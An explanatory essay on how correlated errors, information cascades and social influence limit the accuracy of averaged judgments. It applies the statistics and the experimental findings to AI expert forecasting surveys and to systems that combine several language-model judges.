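# Keeping judgments independent in AI expert surveys and in systems that combine several AI models

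## Why averaging many judgments works only if their errors differ

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of the average of many people's estimates to be closer to the truth than a typical individual estimate. Francis Galton wrote about it in 1907, and researchers have since found it in forecasting, political polls and game shows. Survey organisations rely on it when they ask panels of experts when AI will reach some capability, or how dangerous it will be, and publish the average or median answer. Engineers rely on it when they put one question to several language models and combine the replies. Both methods improve accuracy by letting errors cancel, which happens only if the judges do not all err in the same direction.

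Suppose 25 experts each name the year in which AI will reach some milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that a commercial AI system can outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every desk occupation, for at most five times the cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert answered 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2039 and a one-in-four chance that it happens after 2065. With that much uncertainty, it matters a lot whether 25 answers provide as much information as 25 independent judgments or only three.

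Agreement among experts does not show whether their errors are correlated. Two good experts will both give early years for near milestones and late years for distant ones, so their answers should correlate. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) makes the same point about jurors. If one competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty, a second is more likely to think so too, because the defendant's actual guilt affects them both. Averaging works less well when judges' errors, the differences between their judgments and the truth, are positively correlated. Error correlation runs from −1 to 1, and it is positive when two judges tend to be too early on the same milestones and too late on the same others. Judges are independent when knowing one judge's error gives you no information about another's.

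### How much 25 answers are worth

Take n equally good judges. Each judge's error averages zero over many questions and has variance s², and every pair of judges has the same error correlation r. The error of their average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring the sum gives n squared terms, each worth s² on average, and n(n − 1) cross terms, each worth rs². Dividing by n² leaves

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{s^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n} = s^2\left[r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

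With r = 0 this is the textbook s²/n, which falls towards zero as the panel grows. With r above zero, only the second part in the brackets shrinks, and rs² remains however many judges join. The effective number of judgments is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If the correlation between any two experts' errors is r = 0.3, the average of the 25 experts is only as accurate as the average of 25/8.2, or about 3.05, independent ones. Adding more experts can't raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.33. Suppose a single expert's error has a standard deviation of ten years. Averaging 25 independent experts would reduce it to two years, but averaging these 25 reduces it only to 5.7, and adding more experts could not bring it below about 5.5.

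| Error correlation | 5 judges | 25 judges | 100 judges | No limit on judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 7.35 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 3.05 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 1.62 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and they called the upper bounds on that number "remarkably low". They also found that the information's value to a decision-maker can level off well below the value of knowing the truth, and that each further source can add rapidly less. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, gave a geometric explanation and concluded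 that one more correlated expert adds "usually very little".

The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration. We can't calculate r from the 25 answers, because measuring their errors requires knowing the truth, and the milestone lies in the future. Professional economists' forecasts, however, can be checked every quarter. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) uses the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023 and estimates error correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Averaging five forecasters cut the mean squared error of one-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts by about a third compared with a single forecaster, and averaging fifteen cut it by only 39 percent. For growth, the reductions were 16 and about 19 percent. AI timelines are a different subject, but if their forecasters even loosely resemble economists,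 0.3 is probably too low.

The derivation assumed equal variances and equal correlations, which no real panel has. Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula still holds for unequal judges if s² stands for their average variance and r for their average covariance divided by that average variance. For a subset of the panel, the formula gives the expected result over all subsets of that size. The equality assumptions do guarantee that a plain average is the best weighted average. Where judges differ in skill or in how much their errors overlap, unequal weights could in principle do better.

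Averaging cancels errors only if they average zero, so it cannot remove a bias that all the judges share. If AI experts as a group lean ten years early, their average forecast tends to be ten years early whether the survey has 25 respondents or 25,000. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) splits each judgment into a bias common to all judges, a part that varies between judges, and noise, and shows that averaging leaves the common bias unchanged. The median, which surveys often report instead of the mean, has the same problem, because a shift in every answer moves it by the same amount. Averaging may still be the better choice when a panel is biased. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* that a weighted average almost always beats trying to pick the single best member, because averaging reduces variance enough to make up for the bias.

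They also found that a crowd does best when its members' errors are negatively correlated rather than independent, so that one member tends to guess too high where another guesses too low. Averaging two judges whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 is as accurate as averaging four independent judges. Large panels cannot have a strongly negative average correlation, because their members cannot all err in opposite directions from one another. For 25 people, the average correlation cannot fall below −1/24.

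### Spread among the answers

The variance formula describes what happens over many questions. A second piece of algebra holds for any single set of answers, with no assumptions about probability. Write each judge's error as the error of the average plus that judge's distance from the average. Square this, then take the mean over the judges. The cross term vanishes, because the distances from an average sum to zero, and what remains is

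$$(\text{error of the average})^2 = \text{mean squared individual error} - \text{spread}$$

where the spread is the mean squared distance of the answers from their average. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives this derivation and credits the identity to the machine-learning researchers Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994.

Suppose three experts answer 2034, 2043 and 2049, and the milestone arrives in 2040. Their errors are −6, 3 and 9 years, so the mean squared error is (36 + 9 + 81)/3 = 42. The average answer is 2042, and the answers lie 8, 1 and 7 years from it, so the spread is (64 + 1 + 49)/3 = 38. Subtracting the spread from the mean squared error leaves 4, which is the square of the average answer's two-year error.

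Suppose the first expert now sees the other two answers and moves to 2046, halfway between them. That expert was six years early and is now six years late, so the mean squared individual error is still 42. But the spread has fallen to 6, and the average has moved to 2046, raising its squared error from 4 to 36. The first expert's error is the same size as before, but it used to offset the others' errors and now adds to them. If all three experts had instead moved to 2042, each would have been only two years out, and the average would not have changed. Losing spread does not make the average less accurate if the mean squared individual error falls by the same amount.

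The identity is consistent with the variance formula. For equally good judges, the expected spread is s²(1 − r)(n − 1)/n, and subtracting it from s² gives the variance of the average. Correlated errors make the average less accurate because they reduce the spread without making any judge more accurate.

A panel should not seek out disagreement for its own sake. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the identity guarantees only that the squared error of the average never exceeds the mean squared individual error. Recruiting someone with wild opinions raises both the spread and the individual errors. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes this objection to writers who treat diversity as a cause of accuracy, and gives an example in which the spread more than triples while the squared error of the average grows more than fortyfold.

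### Votes

For yes-or-no questions, majority voting takes the place of averaging. In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters are right or wrong independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches 1. If three voters are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 64.8 percent when p = 0.6. The probability rises to about 85 percent with 25 such voters and about 98 percent with 101.

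When voters' errors are correlated, adding more voters may not make the majority almost certain to be right. Suppose the available evidence is sound on four questions in five, and each voter is right on those with probability 0.7. On the fifth, the evidence is misleading and each voter is right with probability 0.2. Each voter is then right 60 percent of the time, and the correlation between voters is only about 0.17. Yet a majority vote is right 79 percent of the time with 25 voters and only 80 percent with a million, because a larger group is more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives the general rule that the majority of a very large group is right as often as the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the times they are neutral.

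A majority vote of three voters in this example is right 64.8 percent of the time, exactly as often as with three independent voters. The loss from correlated votes therefore depends on both the pairwise correlation and how often all the voters fail together. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) assumes that the voters' common accuracy varies between questions according to a beta distribution. Under that assumption, the accuracy of a three-way majority falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ to p as the correlation rises from 0 to 1. Panels of language models can be far from independent; the nine model judges tested in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth 2.18 independent votes.

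### Where dependence comes from

An obvious source of shared errors is contact between judges. A judge's private judgment is the conclusion that judge reaches before learning the others' answers. Once judges hear each other, their final answers may depend on one another as well as on the evidence. In the extreme case that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, most people follow one opinion leader, so the majority is no more accurate than the leader.

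Judges who are kept apart can't influence each other, but they can still make the same errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are independent as long as the voters do not influence each other. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witness, and if the witness lied, they will tend to be wrong together. Evidence that several judges all have is called shared information, and an average counts it once for each judge who used it. Even irrelevant circumstances can lead judges to err together. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the hypothetical example of sunny weather putting a whole jury in a forgiving mood.

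Judges may also err together because they learned to think alike. Forecasters from one school will extrapolate the same kind of curve even from different data. Language models trained on similar material are a similar case. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the errors of model judges correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Choosing judges who think differently offers only limited protection, because the cues they rely on may themselves be correlated. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu modelled the correlation between two judges from five factors, including the number of cues available, the weight each judge gives them and how consistently the judges apply those weights. The correlation among the cues proved central. If computing power, investment and benchmark scores all rise together, experts who watch different ones will arrive at similar dates.

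Experts interviewed separately may still share influences. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, conducted one at a time in August and September 2025. Ten came through professional networks and referrals, though the interviewers asked for people who might disagree. Researchers at the leading AI companies described regular internal discussions of the topic. Several participants relied on the same measure of progress, the nonprofit METR's measure of the length of task that AI systems can complete. Participants also reported that colleagues with similar affiliations tend to think alike. None of this shows that their errors correlate, since their expectations have not yet been tested against outcomes, but it gives little reason to treat them as 25 independent judges.

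### What independence costs

Contact between judges can also spread evidence that some of them lack, and a panel that forbids contact loses this benefit. Suppose each of 25 experts has two pieces of evidence, a public report that all of them have read and one observation of their own. Each piece points to a year with an error of ten years (standard deviation), and the errors of the 26 pieces are independent. An expert working alone averages the two and has an error of 7.1 years. The average of the 25 separate judgments has an error of 5.1 years. The error remains that large because the report makes up half of every answer, and so half of the average, though it is only one of the 26 pieces of evidence. An analyst who knew what the report contained could reduce its weight, but the answers alone don't show how much of each came from the report.

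Now the experts meet. If they all adopt the first speaker's answer, the error goes back up to 7.1 years. If they each describe their own observation and everyone weighs all 26 pieces of evidence equally, the error is 2.0 years. In both cases the experts agree completely, so their error correlation is 1 and their effective number of judgments is one. Someone who saw only the final answers could not tell which meeting had taken place.

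## Information cascades: when people choose one after another

When 25 experts answer a question in turn and can hear one another, the later ones may have good reason to set their own evidence aside. The earlier answers probably reflect evidence too, and several of them together can outweigh what any one expert knows. Two 1992 papers modelled groups in which everyone reasons this way and nobody values agreement for its own sake. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, defined a cascade as a run of choices in which each person does best to follow the earlier choices regardless of their own information. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached much the same result.

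### The model, person by person

Suppose experts are asked whether AI will reach some milestone by 2040, and yes and no start out equally likely. They answer aloud in a fixed order, and each hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. Each expert also has one private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70 percent of the time, and errors in the signals are independent. All the experts want to be right, know how reliable the signals are, and know that the others reason as they do. An expert who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own signal.

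By Bayes' rule, each yes signal multiplies the odds of yes by 0.7/0.3, and each no signal divides them by the same amount. If there are d more yes signals than no signals, then

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{d}$$

A lead of one signal makes yes 70 percent likely, a lead of two 84.5 percent and a lead of three 92.7 percent.

The first expert has only their own signal and follows it, so everyone else can tell what it was. The second expert knows that signal as well as their own. If the two signals agree, the second expert follows both, and if they conflict, they cancel out and the second expert follows their own. Either way, the second answer reveals the second expert's signal.

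The third expert is the first who may have to go against their own evidence. If the first two said yes and the third has a no signal, there are two yes signals against one no, so yes is still 70 percent likely and the third expert says yes. The third expert would also have said yes with a yes signal, so the fourth learns nothing from that answer. The fourth expert therefore faces the same two yes signals and says yes as well, and so does everyone after that. The 25th expert hears 24 yes answers, which contain no more evidence than the first two did.

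If the first two experts disagree, their signals cancel and the third is back in the position of the first. A cascade therefore starts as soon as one answer leads by two. Within any pair, both signals are right with probability 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.09, and they split with probability 0.42. A split only postpones the matter, so the probability that the cascade is wrong is

$$\frac{0.09}{0.49+0.09}\approx 0.155$$

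or about 16 percent. The wait is short. A cascade has begun by the tenth answer in about 99 percent of runs.

If the same 25 experts voted privately, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. When they answer in turn, they end up right 84.5 percent of the time, hardly better than the 83.7 percent for a majority of five private votes.

In the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a person who faces a tie flips a coin. This makes wrong cascades more common because a second expert with a conflicting signal sometimes copies the first, so a cascade can start from a single signal.

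| Accuracy of each signal | Wrong cascade, ties go to own signal | Wrong cascade, ties go to a coin flip | Wrong majority, 25 private votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30.8% | 36.8% | 15.4% |
| 70% | 15.5% | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 5.9% | 14.3% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 6.0% | below 0.001% |

Banerjee gives an example in which a single choice starts a cascade. A hundred people arrive one by one at two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Before anyone gets a signal, A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine people have signals in favour of B, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first, so the second person follows the initial odds and also goes to A. Everyone else does too, although the 100 signals together make it practically certain that B is better.

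If the second person had followed their own signal, the third would have known about it and chosen B. Copying doesn't harm the person who copies, but it deprives everyone after them of a piece of evidence, which Banerjee calls the "herd externality." People who don't yet know their place in the queue might therefore all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices. In the example with 25 experts, if the first five answer privately and the other 20 hear those five answers before speaking in turn, the resulting cascade is right about 90 percent of the time.

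The order in which people speak also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed person goes first, everyone else follows, however small that person's advantage. If the first expert's signal is right 71 percent of the time and the others' 70 percent, a second expert with a conflicting signal defers, and the group is wrong 29 percent of the time. If the first expert is right only 69 percent of the time, the second expert's answer reveals their own signal, and the group is wrong only about 20 percent of the time. Someone with much better evidence is more useful late in the order because they can break a cascade, which in this example takes a signal that is right more than 84.5 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the least informed should ideally go first, though they doubt that such an order would arise on its own.

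### New evidence can break a cascade

Unlike other causes of uniformity, such as punishment for dissent or a wish to fit in, a cascade does not get stronger as more people join, because they add no evidence. If experts are in a yes cascade and an independent public report, as reliable as one private signal, points to no, the public evidence for yes falls from a lead of two signals to a lead of one. An expert with a no signal then faces a tie and says no, and an expert with a yes signal says yes, so the answers are informative again, whether three people or three million had joined. In the version with coin flips, even weaker evidence is enough. If private signals are right 70 percent of the time, a public report that is right only 57 percent of the time can make answers informative again.

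A misleading report can reopen a correct cascade in the same way, but this is less likely to change the final outcome than reopening a wrong one. After one contrary report, a correct cascade ends up correct again about 95 percent of the time, while a wrong one ends up correct about 59 percent of the time.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated how public reports affect cascades among 1,000 people whose signals are right 75 percent of the time. Without public reports, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. With an average of one report per 1,000 people, the probability is 0.86, and with ten it is 0.98. They prove that once a cascade has begun, everyone benefits from public information. But before the first choice, a weak public report can leave some people worse off. It gives everyone a little evidence, but it can also make the first person's choice less informative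 to the next person, and this loss can be larger than the gain. Giving a panel a sketchy briefing before its members speak in turn could therefore do harm.

### When rational people don't get stuck

In the example, nobody's evidence can be stronger than a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, so nobody can overrule a lead of two. In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (1996, final version 2000), Smith and Sørensen proved that this kind of limit makes permanent wrong herds possible. If there is always some chance that the next person has evidence strong enough to overturn any lead, someone eventually breaks a wrong herd. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* points out that this focus on signal strength is tied to models with only two possible states of the world, and that in general people's preferences matter as well.

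The result offers little reassurance for a panel of 25, because it describes only what happens eventually. Smith and Sørensen found that where a correct herd is inevitable, the average time before it starts is infinite, unless some signals settle the question outright. Evidence about AI timelines is also probably bounded in practice, since it is hard to think of a private observation an expert could have today that would justify near-certainty about 2040.

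The other way to avoid a cascade is to let people give more detailed answers. A yes or no doesn't show how close the decision was, but a detailed answer can reveal the signal behind it. Bikhchandani and colleagues credit a 1993 analysis by the economist In Ho Lee with showing that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges to the correct one.

When experts give probability forecasts one after another, the first two announce 70 percent and 84.5 percent if both have yes signals. A third expert then announces 92.7 percent with a yes signal or 70 percent with a no signal, so everyone can work out which signal the third expert had, even though both forecasts favor yes. The 25th forecast therefore reflects all 25 signals and leans the right way about 98 percent of the time, as often as a private majority vote.

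Cascades return in a milder form if the experts round their forecasts to the nearest 10 percent. Each new signal can still be inferred from the forecast until one side leads by five signals. If yes is ahead by that much, the next expert forecasts 100 percent whether their own signal is yes or no. But a group in such a cascade is wrong only 1.4 percent of the time.

People can herd even when they choose from a continuous range of options. In Banerjee's formal model, they do so because only the exactly correct option is rewarded. Moving a little towards one's own signal brings no benefit, so each person either copies someone else's choice or fully follows their own signal. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem when they use scoring rules that reward honest probabilities.

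### Counting copied forecasts as fresh evidence

All this assumes that people know how much each forecaster took from others. In 2010 the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin studied "naive herders", who instead believe that every earlier choice reflects only the private information of the person who made it.

In the table, five experts give probability forecasts. The correct answer is yes, but the first two experts have misleading signals. The careful experts account for copying, while the naive ones treat each earlier forecast as independent evidence.

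| Expert | Signal | Careful forecast of yes | Naive forecast of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | no | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 3 | yes | 30% | 15.5% |
| 4 | yes | 50% | 3.3% |
| 5 | yes | 70% | 0.1% |

The two columns first differ at the third expert. The naive expert's yes signal cancels the first expert's no, which leaves the second expert's forecast of 15.5 percent. The naive expert treats that forecast as one person's strong evidence, although half of it came from the first expert. The fourth expert makes the same mistake with three forecasts, and later experts make it with even more. The first signal ends up with half the total weight and the second with a quarter, however many experts follow. If the signals are equally strong, the last forecast therefore leans the way the first signal pointed unless every later signal opposes it. A group of 25 naive experts ends up on the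 wrong side about 30 percent of the time, which is no better than the first expert alone and about twice the rate in the yes-or-no cascade. The last expert is usually almost certain.

Eyster and Rabin proved that naive herders can converge on the wrong answer even in settings where rational people never would. Naive herders become fully confident whether or not they are right, so watching others can leave them worse off on average than using only their own information.

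Most forecasters surely know that their colleagues read each other, so complete naivety is an extreme assumption. But giving every earlier forecast less weight does not fully solve the problem. If each of 25 experts counts every earlier forecast at a fifth of its face value, the first signal still gets a sixth of the total weight in the last forecast, compared with a twenty-fifth under equal weighting. The discount needs to remove what each forecaster copied, and an outsider usually can't tell how much that was.

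### Laboratory tests

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first laboratory test of the model in 1997. They used two urns, one with two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other with one "a" and two "b". The experimenters picked an urn at random and privately showed each of six participants one ball drawn from it, replacing the ball after each draw. The participants announced in turn which urn they thought it was and earned money if they were right. Each draw had a two-thirds chance of pointing to the correct urn. In the version with these urns, a cascade formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and some of the cascades settled on the wrong urn.

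Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and added a version that rewarded participants for conforming to other people's reports. They observed substantial cascades there too. Experts who worry about looking foolish may have a similar incentive to agree with others regardless of the evidence.

Later experiments showed that people follow others less readily than the model predicts. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 cascade experiments and examined situations where following others was the better choice. In most of these situations, participants did not follow. On average, they went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, whereas a rational person would do so at any odds above 1 to 1. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker put their earnings in these situations at 53 percent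 of the maximum, only slightly more than random choices would have earned.

The size of this bias is disputed. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's article, reanalysed 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. About 95 percent of the data was common to both analyses. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the results, although the participants knew the true figure. In four treatments, the resulting estimates implied that the first person in line should have gone against their own signal, which can never be right. With the true figures, participants made the better choice 60 percent of the time when they should have followed others, compared with Weizsäcker's 44 percent. They switched when the probability that their signal was wrong reached 0.61 (odds of about 1.6 to 1), compared with Weizsäcker's 0.68. They earned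 87 percent of what the best choice would have paid.

The correction seems right insofar as people can only respond to the odds they know, and it leaves a smaller bias in the same direction. When participants should have relied on their own signal, they did so 92 percent of the time. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also mention that the bias nearly disappeared in one large experiment of their own, with almost 20,000 observations. Other kinds of experiment have found a bias in the same direction as Weizsäcker's. *Social information use and social information waste* (2021) reviewed five experimental tasks and found at least 45 studies in which participants clearly underweighted information from others.

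This stubbornness hurts the individual somewhat but helps the group. If the experts in the example kept following their own signals until the odds against them exceeded 3 to 1, a cascade would need a lead of three instead of two, and the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from about 16 to about 7 percent. In Anderson and Holt's urns, a person whose draw conflicts with a lead of two faces odds of exactly 2 to 1 if everyone before them chose rationally. Those odds are right at Weizsäcker's average threshold, so it makes sense that cascades formed in many but not all of their rounds.

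These findings do not rule out naive herding. Someone can give too little weight to other people's choices in general and still fail to notice that the fifth choice copied the first. In most of these experiments, following a longer run of identical choices was also the right thing to do, so a naive participant and a careful one would often have made the same choice.

### Music Lab

The best-known test outside the urn experiments is Music Lab, which the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. Visitors to their website could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In each of two experiments, the site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine separate "worlds". Visitors in eight of the worlds saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, while those in the ninth saw no information about other people. The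 first experiment showed the songs in a grid in random order, and the second listed them by number of downloads.

Because all the worlds started from zero with the same songs, differences between them show how much depended on early choices. Seeing the counts made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict, and the effect was stronger when songs were listed by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could finish at almost any rank.

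The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the data in 2022 and found that the worlds partly corrected themselves. He compared each song's downloads with its appeal, measured by its downloads in the world without download counts, separately for the first and second half of each run. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which repeated Music Lab with language models, also gives figures for the original human data. In the first experiment, the correlation between downloads and appeal rose from 0.633 in the first half to 0.773 in the second, and in the second experiment it rose from 0.575 to 0.660. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds.

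This is to be expected if private signals can be strong. Visitors could hear a song before deciding whether to download it, and someone who disliked a popular song had evidence that no download count could override. But visitors listened to fewer than four songs on average, and a good song that nobody tried could not recover. That helps explain why a song's popularity stayed further from its appeal when the most downloaded songs were at the top of the page. Hashemi and colleagues found that in that experiment, the first 30 visitors' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did.

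Music Lab measured taste, so it had no correct answer, and "appeal" means only what people chose without seeing the counts. Every visitor could also check the crowd's opinion quickly and fairly reliably by listening to the song. An expert who hears colleagues predict that AI will reach a milestone by 2040 has no comparable check until then.

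## What seeing other people's estimates does to the average

Experts who can't check their colleagues' forecasts against the outcome can still move part of the way towards them. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of how a group's numbers change when everyone does this. Each person starts with their own estimate. In every round, all of them replace their current estimate with a weighted average of the whole group's estimates, including their own:

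$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here w_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and people keep some weight on their own answers, the estimates converge on a single number. That number is a weighted average of the starting estimates, in which person j's weight v_j satisfies

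$$v_j=\sum_i v_i\,w_{ij}$$

The weight v_j measures person j's influence. It is large if influential people listen to person j, or if person j relies mostly on their own estimate.

Suppose the three experts who forecast 2034, 2043 and 2049 for a milestone that arrives in 2040 see each other's answers and revise their own. Each gives half the weight to their own answer and a quarter to each of the others. After one round they answer 2040, 2042.25 and 2043.75. Their average is still 2042, but each answer is only a quarter as far from it as before. After a second round the average is unchanged, but all three answers lie between 2041.5 and 2042.5, so their range no longer includes the true year.

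Now suppose one expert is influential. That expert weighs the answers as before, but the other two ignore each other and each give half the weight to their own answer and half to the influential expert's. The influential expert's starting answer then makes up half of the final answer, and the others' make up a quarter each.

| Influential expert | That expert's error (years) | Final answer | Final error (years) |
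|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | – | 2042 | 2 |
| the one who said 2034 | −6 | 2040 | 0 |
| the one who said 2043 | 3 | 2042.25 | 2.25 |
| the one who said 2049 | 9 | 2043.75 | 3.75 |

The group's average was too late, so giving more influence to the expert who said 2034 moves it earlier and makes it exactly right, even though 2034 is twice as far from the truth as 2043, the most accurate of the three estimates. Giving more influence to the expert who said 2043 makes the average slightly less accurate.

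Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reduce the movement of the average to a product:

$$\text{change in the average}=s\times c\times\rho$$

where s is the standard deviation of the starting estimates, c is the standard deviation of people's influence divided by its mean, and ρ is the correlation between influence and starting estimates. When the expert who said 2049 is influential, the change is about 6.16 × 0.354 × 0.803, or 1.75 years. The average stays put if everyone has equal influence (c = 0), or if influence is unrelated to what people think (ρ = 0).

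### The Zurich experiment

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested 144 students at ETH Zurich in groups of 12. They asked six questions about Switzerland, such as the number of murders registered in 2006 and the length of the border with Italy. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everybody's answers from all earlier rounds. Students earned money for each answer within 40 percent of the truth, and more for closer answers, so they were not paid for agreeing with the group.

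Many students got the order of magnitude wrong. Switzerland's population density was 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean of the first answers to 2,644. The geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms, was 132. Across all the questions, the ordinary mean beat an individual's first answer only 21.3 percent of the time, compared with 77.1 percent for the mean on the logarithmic scale. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used logarithms to measure both spread and error.

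Seeing others' answers greatly reduced the spread, whichever form the feedback took. It also slightly reduced the error of the average, especially when students saw only the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this drop in error to their choice of questions. The mean shown to students was far too high and the geometric mean was too low, so moving towards the mean they saw brought the geometric mean closer to the truth. Without feedback, spread and error barely changed over the five rounds.

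After feedback, the truth also lay nearer the edge of the group's range of answers. For each group, Lorenz and colleagues counted the answers above and below the truth and took the smaller count, which is 6 when the truth is in the middle of the 12 answers and 0 when it lies outside them. Feedback lowered this number by about one. From the first answer to the last, confidence also rose considerably more among students who had seen others' answers than among those who had not.

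The average did not get worse, although the paper's title suggests that it did. But the group now looked more united and more certain, which made it harder to judge from the answers how reliable the average was.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that the students' own answers had become more accurate, which also increased their earnings. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, said they would expect this, because individual errors shrink when answers move closer together around an equally accurate average. They were concerned about an outside decision-maker who sees a confident group with small disagreements and assumes that the truth lies somewhere between its answers. They thought this danger arises because people are trying to improve their own answers.

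The two sides measured different things, and both were right about what they measured. But Farrell's point weakens the claim by Lorenz and colleagues that the students grew more confident without becoming more accurate, which was true only of the average. Each student's own answer had typically improved, so some extra confidence was justified.

Later experiments support Farrell on individuals. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016), people in groups of six estimated proportions on a 100-point scale. Their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they saw the others' answers, then to 9.8 after a second look. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found comparable improvements whether people saw all the answers or only their average, so the choice between the two may not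 matter much.

Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six earlier experiments, including the one in Zurich, which together contained 2,236 cases of a group answering a question. The spread of estimates fell in 90 percent of cases, by an average of about 64 percent in those cases. People who revised their answers usually got closer to the truth, and in most settings this was true even when the group's average got worse. The most accurate quarter of participants also tended to improve.

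An expert who is more accurate than the group's average can still benefit from giving that average a little weight. Suppose the expert's squared error is on average a quarter of the group average's, and the two errors are independent. The expert does best by keeping 80 percent of the weight on their own answer. Any weight between 60 and 100 percent is better than ignoring the group, and anything below 60 percent is worse.

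### Networks with and without a centre

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, varied who could see whose answers. They placed 1,040 people in online networks of 40 and asked them, for example, how many candies were in a jar or what percentage of a crowd wore hats. Participants first answered alone, then revised twice, each time after seeing their neighbours' average answer. In 13 decentralised networks, everyone had four neighbours. In 13 centralised ones, one randomly chosen person was connected to the other 39, who saw only that person's answers. Another 320 people revised twice without seeing anyone else's answers.

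The table gives the results in units of the standard deviation of people's first answers to each question.

| Condition and measure | First answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised: standard deviation within the group | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Decentralised: individual error | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Decentralised: error of the average | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| No contact: individual error | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| No contact: error of the average | 0.69 | 0.68 |
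| Centralised, central person pulls towards the truth: error of the average | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central person pulls away from the truth: error of the average | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The average improved in 12 of the 13 decentralised networks, but its error fell by only about 10 percent. In a thesis with the same title, Becker (2018) argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a gain of this size. The standard deviation of the answers fell by 43 percent, so someone who judged the average by how closely people agreed would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

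The centralised networks showed no reliable change overall, because the good and bad cases offset each other. The group's average closely followed the central person. The gap between that person's first answer and the average had a correlation of 0.92 with the average's later movement. Choosing a better central person would have been difficult in these tasks, because people's errors on one type of question barely correlated with their errors on another (0.03 to 0.04). Real groups may also have an unplanned centre. Pilgrim and Becker cite evidence that free discussion creates one, because some people talk more or are more persuasive.

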